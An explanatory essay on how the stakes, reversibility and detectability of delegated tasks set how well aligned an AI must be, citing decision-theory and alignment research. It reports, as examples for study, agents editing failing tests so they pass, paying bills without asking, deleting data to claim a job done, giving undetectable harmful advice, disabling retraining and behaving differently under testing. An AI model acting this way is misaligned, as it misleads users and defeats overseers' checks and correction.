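# How the stakes of delegated tasks determine the priority of AI alignment

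## What makes an AI's error serious, and when is it misalignment?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it acts for intend. The term also refers to the research field that tries to improve it. The field has become more important as people have handed over a wider range of work to machines. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, gave image classification, search ranking and email autocompletion as typical jobs for AI at the time, and saw it moving into loan decisions, financial trading, utility management and national defence. Since then, developers have built agents by connecting language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to tools that let them run code, send messages or move money.

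Delegation means giving an AI system a task together with some authority to decide or act. As Korinek and Balwit point out, a delegate may have more time or better knowledge than the person who delegates, but neither is much use without the freedom to act. That freedom causes damage when the delegate's aims differ from the delegator's. Economists call this the principal-agent problem and study how contracts can steer a worker whose goals are already fixed, but an AI's developer has to give it its goals in the first place.

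Korinek and Balwit attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps describe what it does, which need not imply anything about an inner life. They also distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with the interests of everyone it affects. A recommendation system that maximises engagement exactly as its owner wishes, and polarises its users in the process, is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

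### Lack of skill, misunderstanding and wrong aims

An agent can have the right aim and still fail because it lacks knowledge or skill. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line, not knowing that the line needs maintenance. They call this a mistake.

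Misunderstanding an instruction is a different kind of failure from carrying it out badly, because the assistant may perform the wrong task without error. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

An AI can also pursue something the user did not want. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, describes an agent that modifies failing tests instead of fixing the code. The tests then pass, but the software is still broken. This is hard to explain as ignorance of what the tests were for.

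Nearly everyone would call the edited tests misalignment and few would call the burnt-out power line that, but usage differs on the wiped desktop. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes behaviour alignment (the system does what a human wants) from intent alignment (the system tries to), and credits the second idea to Paul Christiano. An assistant that misreads a request while trying to serve the user is still aligned by the intent standard, yet OpenAI classifies the desktop example under "misaligned goals". Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they extend "knowingly" to cover biases that training has made instinctive.

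These differences affect published counts of misalignment. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts any tool call that doesn't fit the request as misalignment, such as when a user asks the agent to request $30 and it proposes sending money instead. This includes calls to the right tool with the wrong parameters, such as a wrong amount. *HiL-Bench* classifies incorrect parameters as a failure of tool use, separate from alignment, so the same payment error would count as misalignment in the first paper but not in the second. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real programming sessions, also uses a broad definition, which includes every failure to carry out an explicit instruction, whatever the cause.

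The narrow sense of misalignment, a departure in aim, is more useful for thinking about stakes because errors of aim need different remedies from other errors. More skill would have saved the power line, and a clarifying question would have saved the desktop. Neither would do much to stop an agent that edits tests, and more skill might only make the edits harder to spot. The distinction is less clear when an agent has reason to doubt its reading of an instruction and goes ahead anyway. One agent in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* took an underspecified instruction as permission to pay overdue tickets, and paid them without asking. An agent that aimed to do what the user wanted would have had a reason to check first.

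### Why the size of a loss does not reveal its cause

Suppose an agent working overnight deletes a company's customer database. The company's loss is the same whether the agent confused two file names, took "clear out the old records" to mean all the records, or deleted the database to get rid of an error message so that it could report the job as complete.

The same kind of failure can also do almost no harm. Korinek and Balwit describe a man who tells his phone assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes his boss instead of his brother. Like the wiped desktop, this is a misunderstanding, but it only embarrasses him. Similarly, an agent that edits the tests has the same wrong aim in a hobby project as in hospital software. The harm depends largely on what the agent had access to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for policymakers from the Washington research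 institute CSIS, notes that ordinary errors such as invented facts can do serious harm and still be failures of reliability rather than strategic behavior.

Better records help, up to a point. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, another Google DeepMind paper, observe that when agents pass subtasks to one another the work becomes so opaque that incompetence is hard to tell from malice. But even a complete log of one failure is thin evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

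error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to go wrong in the same direction every time. Variance is the scatter between repeated runs of the same model on the same task. The researchers generally ran each question at least 30 times to estimate the two. The company with the missing database has only one run, which isn't enough to tell whether the error came from bias or variance.

Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, Hägele and colleagues found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. (The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025.) They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But statistical bias, the consistent part of a model's error, is not the same as a wrong aim. A model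 that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times out of 30 may just lack the knowledge to answer it.

Shah and colleagues, however, think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to harm humanity significantly, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make harm on that scale from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The two views are compatible if accidents cause most everyday losses and wrong aims cause most of the enormous ones. That remains a guess, because neither paper includes observations of enormous losses.

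### The components of stakes

The stakes of a task are how much better or worse things can turn out depending on how the agent does it. They have several components. Severity is the size of the harm if a given error happens, and probability is the chance of that error on any one occasion. Exposure is how often the agent could make the error. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo the harm. Ease of detection is how likely someone is to notice the error in time.

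Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, and the list includes most of these components under other names. Criticality covers the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it goes badly. Uncertainty includes the probability of success. Verifiability is the difficulty and cost of checking the result, which is easy for mathematical proofs and formal code verification but hard for open-ended research. Their examples of irreversible tasks are executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email, while drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible. The other characteristics are complexity, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, contextuality (how much background the task needs, and how sensitive it is) and subjectivity, as in designing a "compelling logo". The list omits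 exposure, since it describes one task at a time.

A drafted email and a sent one may contain the same words and differ only in whether the agent had permission to send. Whoever sets an agent's permissions therefore determines much of what is at stake, regardless of the model's alignment. Tomašev and colleagues build their proposal around this. Agents on routine tasks of low criticality and high reversibility could hold standing permissions. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only for the duration of the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. Under their rule for failures, the system may reassign the work automatically if the damage is reversible, but must stop or call a person if it is irreversible and critical.

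A result that is easy to check may still go unchecked for months. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) argues that a misunderstanding does most harm when neither party notices it. People in conversation constantly correct each other with almost no effort, and an AI agent placed between them removes many of the chances to do so. Researchers, too, can measure only the failures they detect. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* records a failure only when the developer objects in the conversation, so its totals omit failures that developers repaired silently or never saw. Timing also matters, because some errors can be reversed only for a while. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, a deleted database can be restored only if someone notices the deletion within that time.

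### Expected loss

The simplest way to combine the components is to multiply them:

expected loss = number of actions × error rate × cost per error

Exposure is the number of actions the AI takes, probability is its error rate, and severity is the harm that remains from each error after any possible repair.

Take an agent with a flaw that appears once in 10,000 actions, say a tendency to mix up customers with similar names. It takes a million actions a year, so the flaw appears about 100 times. At first the agent drafts emails. A member of staff reads each draft, and a mix-up costs $20 of that person's time. The expected loss is 100 × $20, or $2,000 a year. Then the company lets the same agent change its live business systems, where a mix-up alters real orders and accounts at $200,000 a time. The expected loss is now $20 million a year. The model is the same, and so is its flaw. (The dollar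 figures are invented, and the example assumes that the error rate stays put when the job changes.)

The model's makers would have to cut its error rate to one in 100 million actions, or one error a century at this pace, to bring the loss back down to $2,000 by improving the model alone. This calculation doesn't determine how close an agent must come to that rate before anyone gives it the costly job.

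Detection and reversibility lower the average cost per error. Suppose a reviewer catches 99 of every 100 bad changes before they take effect, and each caught change costs $20. The average cost per error falls to 0.99 × $20 + 0.01 × $200,000, or about $2,020, and the annual loss falls to about $202,000. If each of the million reviews costs $1, the total is about $1.2 million, compared with $20 million without review, even though the model is the same.

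The formula leaves out two things. The first is that errors can share a cause. If the 100 errors are independent, the yearly number will usually fall between 80 and 120, and the company can budget for it. But suppose the flaw causes no errors in 99 years out of 100, then causes 10,000 in the remaining year after a faulty update. The average is still 100 errors a year and the expected loss is still $20 million, but the bad year costs $2 billion. This is called tail risk, where much of the expected harm comes from rare and very large losses. Copies of one model share the same flaws, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models could turn single faults into cascading failures.

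The arithmetic also leaves out the fact that some losses can't be repaid. A $2 billion loss would bankrupt a company worth $500 million, so the company could not recover the money over the 99 quiet years. Its customers and creditors would absorb the rest, and if the errors killed people, no later gain would make up for that. An operator that counts only its own losses will stop counting at $500 million, and beyond that point the difference between direct and social alignment affects the calculation. A firm can also learn how often $20 errors occur by making some, but Shah and colleagues note that nobody can wait to observe harms severe enough to damage humanity before deciding what to do.

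Korinek and Balwit claimed in 2022 that alignment becomes more important as delegation happens more often, as it moves into situations where misalignment would be "more costly or even catastrophic", and as people become less able to oversee it. These three factors correspond to exposure, severity and ease of detection, as described above. This section examines the strong form of the severity claim, that misalignment matters most where errors are costly or catastrophic. Multiplying the three numbers doesn't support that claim, because the product gives severity no more weight than exposure. If the email drafter took 10 billion actions a year instead of a million, its $20 errors would also add up to $20 million. If large errors deserve more alignment effort than small ones with the same total, the reason must lie outside the formula, for instance in shared causes, in losses nobody can repay,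 or in agents that behave differently when more is at stake.

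## How well aligned must an AI be before a costly task is handed to it?

The agent that mixes up customers in live business systems costs its owner an average of $20 per change. Letting it work unsupervised is still worthwhile if each correct change saves the owner $50, but not if each saves only $5. To decide how good the agent has to be, the owner needs to know how much correct changes save as well as how large the possible loss is.

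### From gains and losses to a threshold

Count the gain from a right action as 1, the loss from a wrong one as L, and the result of not acting as 0. L is the error penalty, the loss from a wrong action measured in units of the gain from a right one. If the action is right with probability p, its expected value is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Acting is worthwhile when this is at least zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, and so

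p ≥ L / (1 + L)

| Error penalty L | Chance of being right must be at least | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The required percentage barely changes between the last two rows, but the permitted error rate falls by a factor of 10,000. Improving an AI from 99% to 99.9% eliminates nine in ten errors, but its error rate is still a thousand times the limit for an error penalty of 999,999. An AI that can stop and ask a person could apply the same rule to its own answers, though whether current models do so is an empirical question.

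With misalignment, the owner is unsure about the system as well as about each action. Let q be the chance that the system is misaligned, g the average gain from a task if it is aligned, and L the average loss if it isn't, with both now in dollars. Delegating has an expected value of (1 − q) × g − q × L, which is at least zero when

q ≤ g / (g + L)

If a task gains its owner $1,000 when the AI is aligned and loses $1 million when it is misaligned, the highest acceptable chance of misalignment is 1,000 / 1,001,000, or 1 in 1,001. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the owner can expect $998 of gain and $2,000 of loss, and is $1,002 worse off per task on average.

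L depends on how misaligned the system is. The figure of 1 in 1,001 assumes that a misaligned system causes the million-dollar loss on every task, but some misaligned systems do harm only some of the time. An agent that edits failing tests, for example, does no harm when every test passes. If a misaligned system causes the loss in only one task out of 20 and does useful work in the other 19, the average loss is $49,050 and the acceptable chance of misalignment rises to about 1 in 50.

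An AI's lack of skill also lowers the acceptable chance of misalignment. If an aligned system makes the million-dollar error by accident once in 2,000 tasks, its average gain falls to about $500 per task, and the acceptable chance of misalignment halves. But if the people who would otherwise do the work make this error once in 2,000 tasks and an aligned AI never would, their errors cost an average of $500 per task, and the acceptable chance of misalignment rises to about 1 in 670.

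The threshold depends only on the ratio of possible loss to possible gain. A task with a possible gain of $1 million and a possible loss of $1 billion has the same threshold as the task above, 1 in 1,001. Higher stakes therefore raise the standard of alignment only when the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain. This often happens when people give an agent more authority. For instance, permission to send emails without approval saves the user only a click per message, but it adds the possible loss from a harmful email that the user would have stopped.

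### Trusting an AI with everything, or with one job

A single probability of misalignment combines several separate doubts. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, distinguish three: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to those of the person delegating (the principal), and its reach, meaning which choices it can access. They then ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every decision, whatever it turns out to be.

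Even an agent with exactly the principal's values must meet a strict condition called total trust, which Herrmann and colleagues take from Dorst and colleagues (2021). For every quantity and every threshold t, if the principal learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she must then also expect it to be at least t.

When values may differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stronger result, their Theorem 3.4. Write u for the principal's values and v for the agent's. For any two acts a and b, and any beliefs and values the agent might turn out to have:

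if E[u(a) | agent] > E[u(b) | agent], then E_agent[v(a)] > E_agent[v(b)]

The left side gives the principal's expectations once she has learned exactly what the agent believes and values, and the right side gives the agent's own expectations. Whenever she would strictly prefer one act to another with that knowledge, the agent must strictly prefer it too.

The proof shows that one disagreement is enough to rule out universal delegation. Suppose that if the agent had certain beliefs and values, it would prefer b while the principal would prefer a. Herrmann and colleagues construct two plans whose results differ only in that case, where one plan carries out a and the other b. The agent picks the plan with b, so the principal would do better to choose for herself. The theorem assumes that the set of possible acts is rich enough to include such plans.

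The proof does not depend on how much is at stake in the disagreement. A difference worth one cent in one improbable situation rules out universal delegation, just as a preference for blacking out a city would. The theorem therefore gives good reason to doubt that any real AI qualifies for every decision, but it is little help in choosing which decisions to withhold.

Delegating one kind of task is much easier to justify. In an example from the paper, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Someone will offer to sell her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price. An agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She considers the agent far too cautious, because she is certain that it will rain if the agent says 60% and that it will stay dry if the agent says 40%.

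If the ticket costs 50 cents, the agent buys it exactly when rain is coming, so she gains 25 cents on average by delegating and nothing by guessing herself. If it costs 30 cents the agent always buys it, and if it costs 90 cents the agent never does. She would have done the same in both cases. So whatever the price, she never does worse by delegating than by deciding alone, even though she and the agent still disagree. If she knew that the agent's figure was 60%, she would want the 90-cent ticket and the agent would turn it down.

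That example involves different beliefs but identical values. For a difference in values, Herrmann and colleagues give the example of financial advisers, whose clients would rather not pay the fees but hire them because the advice is worth more than the fees. Likewise, a moderately misaligned AI agent can be worth using for a task if its extra accuracy does more good than its misalignment does harm.

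Reach complicates the comparison because the agent may face different choices than the principal would have. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, and Bob, her agent, can open those and two more. They have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box if its average content isn't negative. Alice's boxes have averages of 2, 0 and −1.67, so she leaves the last one shut. Bob's extra boxes have averages of 2.5 and 5.

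Herrmann and colleagues score Alice and Bob by the expected loss from wrong choices minus the expected gain from right ones, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. Alice's average payoff is 0.67 per box, and Bob's is 1.90. Even if Bob charged a fee of 1 per box, which would set his interests against hers, Alice would still gain more by delegating to him. If every box Bob could open were better than Alice's best box, she should delegate to him even if he were trying to give her as little as possible.

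Wider reach can also do harm. If a sixth box contains a loss of 1,000 and pays Bob a commission for opening it, the average falls from 1.90 to about −165 per box. Herrmann and colleagues note that an AI's extra options might include sophisticated manipulation, and that using an AI could draw people into situations they would not otherwise face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. An operator who can't improve an agent's values may still be able to block its access to options that could cause large losses.

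### Limiting what a misaligned AI can influence

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) calculate how much such limits help when the user doesn't know whether the AI is aligned. In their main example, a hospital knows that 40% of patients would benefit from a risky treatment and 60% would not. Treating a patient who would benefit is worth 1, treating one who would not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without the AI's help, the hospital treats nobody, because treating everyone would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

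The hospital then gives the AI another attribute, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The hospital doesn't know how this attribute relates to the need for treatment, so it asks the AI. It treats any group in which the AI reports that at least half the patients need treatment.

In the best case, the 40% group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The hospital treats them all, for a payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the 40% group does and that two-thirds of the 60% group do. The hospital can check this report only against the overall rate in its records, which is 40%, and the report passes because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, for a payoff of −0.6.

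The hospital can reduce the damage by giving the AI an attribute that picks out a smaller group. Suppose the attribute marks just under 20% of patients. To get the hospital to treat the other patients, who make up just over 80%, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That is more than 40% of all patients, which contradicts the records. The AI can therefore influence only the marked group.

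| What the AI receives | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute marking just under 20% of patients | about 0.2 | about −0.2 |
| An attribute marking 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The best option depends on how much weight the hospital gives to the worst case. If that weight is w and the best case gets 1 − w, the 40% attribute is worth 0.4 − w, the 20% attribute is worth 0.2 − 0.4w, and using no AI is worth 0. The hospital should use the 40% attribute if w is below one-third, the 20% attribute if w is between one-third and one-half, and no AI if w is above one-half.

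These cut-offs follow the g/(g+L) rule. If the only options were full access and none, the gain would be 0.4 and the loss 0.6, and the hospital should stop using the AI at a weight of 0.4. The restricted attribute has a gain and a loss of 0.2 each, which raises the limit to 0.5. Halving the AI's influence cuts the loss by two-thirds, so the hospital can use an AI it trusts less.

Restrictions don't always improve the ratio. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the records already prevent the AI from getting the hospital to treat the larger group. If 25% need treatment and the attribute marks 1%, the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to get treatment they don't need, but it can also help at most 1%. Because gain and loss shrink together, the cut-off stays at one-half. The restriction then matters mainly to a hospital with a fixed limit on harm. If 30% of patients need treatment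 and the hospital will accept needless treatment for no more than 10%, it should choose an attribute that marks no more than 10%.

Fudenberg and Liang also consider a hospital with two groups of patients whose need for heart surgery is uncertain. In one group 65% need it, and in the other 52% do. Without the AI, the hospital would operate on everyone. In the 65% group, restricting the AI's influence to 30% of patients raises the worst payoff from −0.35 to 0 and lowers the best only from 0.65 to 0.60. In the 52% group, the hospital must restrict the AI's influence to 4% of patients to get a similar guarantee, and the best payoff drops from 0.52 to 0.08. The hospital should therefore restrict the AI in the 65% group once the weight it puts on the worst case reaches 0.125, but in the 52% group only once that weight reaches about 0.48.

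All these figures assume that a needless treatment does as much harm as a needed one does good. Suppose it does nine times as much harm. The hospital would then treat a group only if the AI reported that at least 90% of it needed treatment. The trick with the 60% group would fail, because 90% of that group is 54% of all patients, and only 40% need treatment. But a misaligned AI could still get the hospital to treat the wrong 40% of patients, causing a loss of 3.6 compared with a best payoff of 0.4, so the cut-off would fall to 10%. Higher stakes therefore make the hospital harder to fool, but they also mean it must be more confident that the AI is aligned before relying on it.

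The details depend on which controls the hospital has. In a revised *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also let the designer set a treatment rate for each group. If nothing limits how strongly the inputs may predict success, every gain in the best case then comes with an equal loss in the worst. This fits the example, where capping treatment at 40% would limit the worst payoff to −0.4. In a later revision, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) find that a designer who accepts more downside risk should extend delegation from people whose records leave their outcomes uncertain, for whom an AI's advice is worth most, to people with more certain outcomes.

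### Can people estimate the chance of misalignment?

A threshold of 1 in 1,001 is useful only to someone who can tell whether the real chance is above or below it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can make a much simpler judgement, predicting what an AI will choose on a user's behalf. The study recruited 300 people in the United States through an online platform in January 2025. They made nine decisions about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, with small sums of money at stake. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot instructed to decide for a busy user, and earned a bonus of 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o, one of the most advanced models at the time.

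| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth the same as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (a game where betrayal always pays the individual more) | 57% | 51% | 10% |

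The predictions were close to people's own choices and far from the AI's. He and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the average prediction equals the average human choice, to 1, where it equals the AI's. The nine decisions scored between 0.08 and 0.20.

Participants also expected the AI to share their personal tastes. Someone who bet 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would bet about 3.7 tokens more. Across the nine decisions, predictions rose by 0.15 to 0.49 units for each unit increase in the person's own choice. The pattern also appeared in a tenth decision that participants had not made themselves, so they weren't simply repeating earlier answers. People who used AI often or paid for it predicted no more accurately than others.

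In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 other people to predict human choices instead of GPT-4o's. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group, but their average predictions were much more accurate. They overestimated people's gifts to a stranger by about 4 tokens, while the first group had underestimated GPT-4o's by about 17.

The cost of underestimating the chance of misalignment depends on the stakes. Suppose an owner believes the chance is 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 200. If a misaligned system would lose $1,000 and an aligned one would gain $1,000, delegating is worthwhile whenever the chance of misalignment is below 50%, so the mistake doesn't change the decision. If the possible loss is $1 million and the gain is still $1,000, the mistake leads the owner to delegate and lose an average of $4,005 per task.

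He and colleagues also show, in a theoretical model, how a better-aligned AI can leave its users worse off. In the model, the loss from delegating is the square of the AI's bias, which is the distance between its choice and the user's ideal one. Suppose a user would lose 1 by choosing without studying the problem, and perceives only half of the AI's bias. With a bias of 2.1, the true loss is 4.41, but the user expects 1.10 and doesn't delegate. If the developer then reduces the bias to 1.9, the true loss falls to 3.61, but the user expects 0.90 and delegates, unless studying the problem would mean an even smaller loss. Delegating after the improvement leaves the user 2.61 worse off than choosing without studying the problem.

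This model predicts over-delegation, but nobody in the experiment delegated anything. The participants had only cents at stake and might have taken more care with a larger sum. GPT-4o had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and when the researchers repeated the comparison with other models, in a few cases the predictions were closer to the AI's choices than to people's. The researchers expect later models to match people's average expectations better, but think people may keep projecting their own tastes onto AI, since one answer can't suit users who want different things. Predicting how generous a chatbot will be is also very different from estimating whether an agent has a dangerous aim. If people struggle with the chatbot, there is little reason to trust their unaided guesses about the agent.

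### Rational agents, known losses and single choices

Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent both have consistent beliefs and preferences and always choose the option with the highest expected value. They accept that neural networks may not work this way, since a model's preferences can be circular or change with the context. They think their result about universal delegation still holds, because an opaque and inconsistent system is even harder to align. That seems right for universal delegation, where a single disagreement is enough to rule it out. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to delegate one kind of task, because an agent whose preferences shift with context may handle a thousand refunds well and the next one badly. Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistency makes up more of a model's error on longer tasks, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

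The AI in Fudenberg and Liang's worst case, by contrast, is too rational. It knows exactly which patients need treatment and chooses the most harmful report that can't be detected from the records, so the −0.6 is a limit on the damage rather than a forecast. Their AI is also either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and they leave partial alignment to future work. An agent that edits tests isn't trying to hurt anyone, so a rule designed for a hostile AI may sacrifice more of the agent's usefulness than necessary.

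Every version of the threshold depends on the size of the loss, which owners rarely know precisely. If the loss is equally likely to be $100,000 or $10 million, the average is $5.05 million, and with a gain of $1,000 the acceptable chance of misalignment is about 1 in 5,000. An owner who assumed a middle figure of $1 million would accept a chance five times as high. Owners may also leave out harm to other people. If $1 million of the damage falls on the company and $9 million on the public, the company's threshold is 1 in 1,001 and society's is 1 in 10,001. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, the acceptable chance approaches zero and the formula is of little use.

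The threshold applies to a single choice, but many delegated tasks repeat, so the owner can learn from experience. An owner who sees 3,000 independent tasks without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An error penalty of 999,999 requires a failure rate below about 1 in 1 million, and reaching the same confidence then takes about 3 million tasks without a failure. Herrmann and colleagues used a standard algorithm to simulate a principal learning by trial and error whether to delegate. They found that the principal reliably settled on the right policy if the payoffs varied little, but that such learning works less well as the stakes rise.

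A good record on harmless tasks also reveals little about a system that would behave differently when more is at stake. Chen and colleagues (2024), cited by Fudenberg and Liang, propose mixing tests with real tasks without telling the AI which is which, so that a misaligned system either eventually reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid being caught. This requires many tests and an AI with imperfect recall.

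## Why do irreversible decisions call for different alignment work?

An owner can learn from an AI's failures only if the owner can recover from them. If an agent sends a clumsy email, someone can apologise and the developer can train the agent to do better. But if it makes a payment that bankrupts the company, retraining it comes too late to help the company. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, uses this difference to separate the problem of aligning AI when decisions are low-stakes from the problem of handling catastrophes. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with this split and describes one half of it as the difficulty of telling whether an AI's action was good or bad.

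### Learning from small mistakes

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions never matters much, so only the AI's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. The setting excludes any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late.

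The email drafter is in this setting as long as a staff member reads every message, but the same model may no longer be in it once it can change live orders.

Christiano's formal definition covers an AI that makes T decisions in a row. Write U(y) for the expected value of the outcome if the AI chooses y now and behaves in a fully aligned way ever after. The definition uses two more quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the largest difference in U that any one decision can make.
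- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The developer can train on everything up to decision t before the AI makes decision t + k.

The goal is to lose no more than this, compared with an aligned system:

loss ≤ order of ρ × k × √T

"Order of" means that the formula ignores constant factors. Because U assumes good behaviour afterwards, ρ excludes any damage that a well-behaved AI would later repair. If an AI deletes a database that has a fresh backup, the only loss is the effort of restoring it, but without a backup all the data is lost. An irreversible decision therefore has a much larger ρ than a reversible one, even if the error is the same.

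Measuring loss this way also lets the developer handle decisions one at a time. Suppose three aligned decisions would produce $100 of value. The AI's first choice reduces the achievable value to $97, its second loses nothing, and its third reduces it to $96. The total loss of $4 is the sum of the losses at each step (3 + 0 + 1). If the developer can score each choice correctly, training on those scores directly reduces the total loss.

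If every error is small, retraining on live data takes care of new situations. An AI may handle an unfamiliar type of request badly for a while, but those requests join the training data, and the AI adapts before its errors add up to much harm. The developer doesn't have to predict the difficult cases and needs only a good objective, meaning a score that ranks the AI's choices as people would want. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said that a good enough objective plus constant retraining should give a good outcome at low stakes, and that he was deliberately setting aside "fast acting catastrophes".

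The √T comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while they act. Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model slightly to reduce its latest errors. If the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point), mathematicians can prove that the total loss from learning grows only with √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

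A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof doesn't cover it. Christiano argues heuristically that if training gets stuck short of the best model, aligned and misaligned models are both held back. He adds that any workable alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. He has said he would revise this view if experiments contradicted it.

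One objection is that the AI should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the job. If the best model that training could find is mediocre, the AI can come close to it and still do worse than the people it replaced. The scores are also idealised, since the value of a decision may depend on facts that emerge years later, and a developer can only train on the best judgement available at the time.

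### When the bound is useful

If each of T decisions can lose up to ρ, then the total at stake is ρT. Dividing the bound by this total gives the largest share the AI should lose, again ignoring constants:

ρk√T / ρT = k/√T

| Decisions (T) | Largest share lost if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% |
| 100 million | 10% |
| 10 billion | 1% |

Retraining more often improves this figure faster than waiting does. With k = 100, the share falls to 1% after 100 million decisions instead of 10 billion. But k counts decisions rather than days, so it is large for busy services. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a month and retrains monthly has a k of 1 billion. At that pace, the bound would take more than 80 million years to fall below 100%. The formula is better treated as a reason to expect improvement than as a forecast.

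The bound becomes useless when one decision can lose everything. In that case ρ is the whole value at stake, and with k = 1,000 and T = 100 million the formula limits the loss to 10 million times that value, which is more than anyone could lose. With these numbers, the bound is useful only if each decision risks less than one ten-millionth of the total, which is $50 for a company worth $500 million.

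Improving an AI's average performance doesn't help much when a single mistake can be irreversible. An AI that chooses well in all but one of 100 million decisions has an almost perfect average, but the good decisions do little to make up for the exception if it destroys the company. The exception could also be a decision to disable retraining, in which case the developer would also lose the means of correcting the AI.

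### Getting it right the first time

When a decision is irreversible, an AI has to behave acceptably the first time, including on inputs unlike any it has seen. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

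In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript to a judge, which he calls an oracle, and ask whether it is catastrophic. The transcripts can be invented, so this training can begin before the agent does any real work. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure of the whole project. A training method therefore has two scores, the probability of catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs.

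The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Christiano also assumes that at least one way of behaving is never catastrophic, whatever happens. One commenter objected that if the judge looks only at outcomes, and any outcome is possible, no behaviour is safe. For example, a meteorite may hit a self-driving car however well it drives. The judge must therefore assess the agent's choices, or the developer must assume some limits on what can happen.

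With unlimited access to the judge, the training method is simple. Before each real episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment, adds any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and starts again. Christiano notes that a competent learner will eventually stop producing catastrophic transcripts. But the number of environments grows exponentially with the number of signals the agent receives. An agent that receives 300 yes-or-no signals in an episode could face 2^300 different sequences, a number with 91 digits.

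Adversarial training replaces this impossible search with an opponent. A second AI, or a person, plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Whenever the opponent succeeds, the developer trains the agent on the transcript. Once the opponent has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode. The hope is that if the opponent can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either, but Christiano didn't think the method could work on its own.

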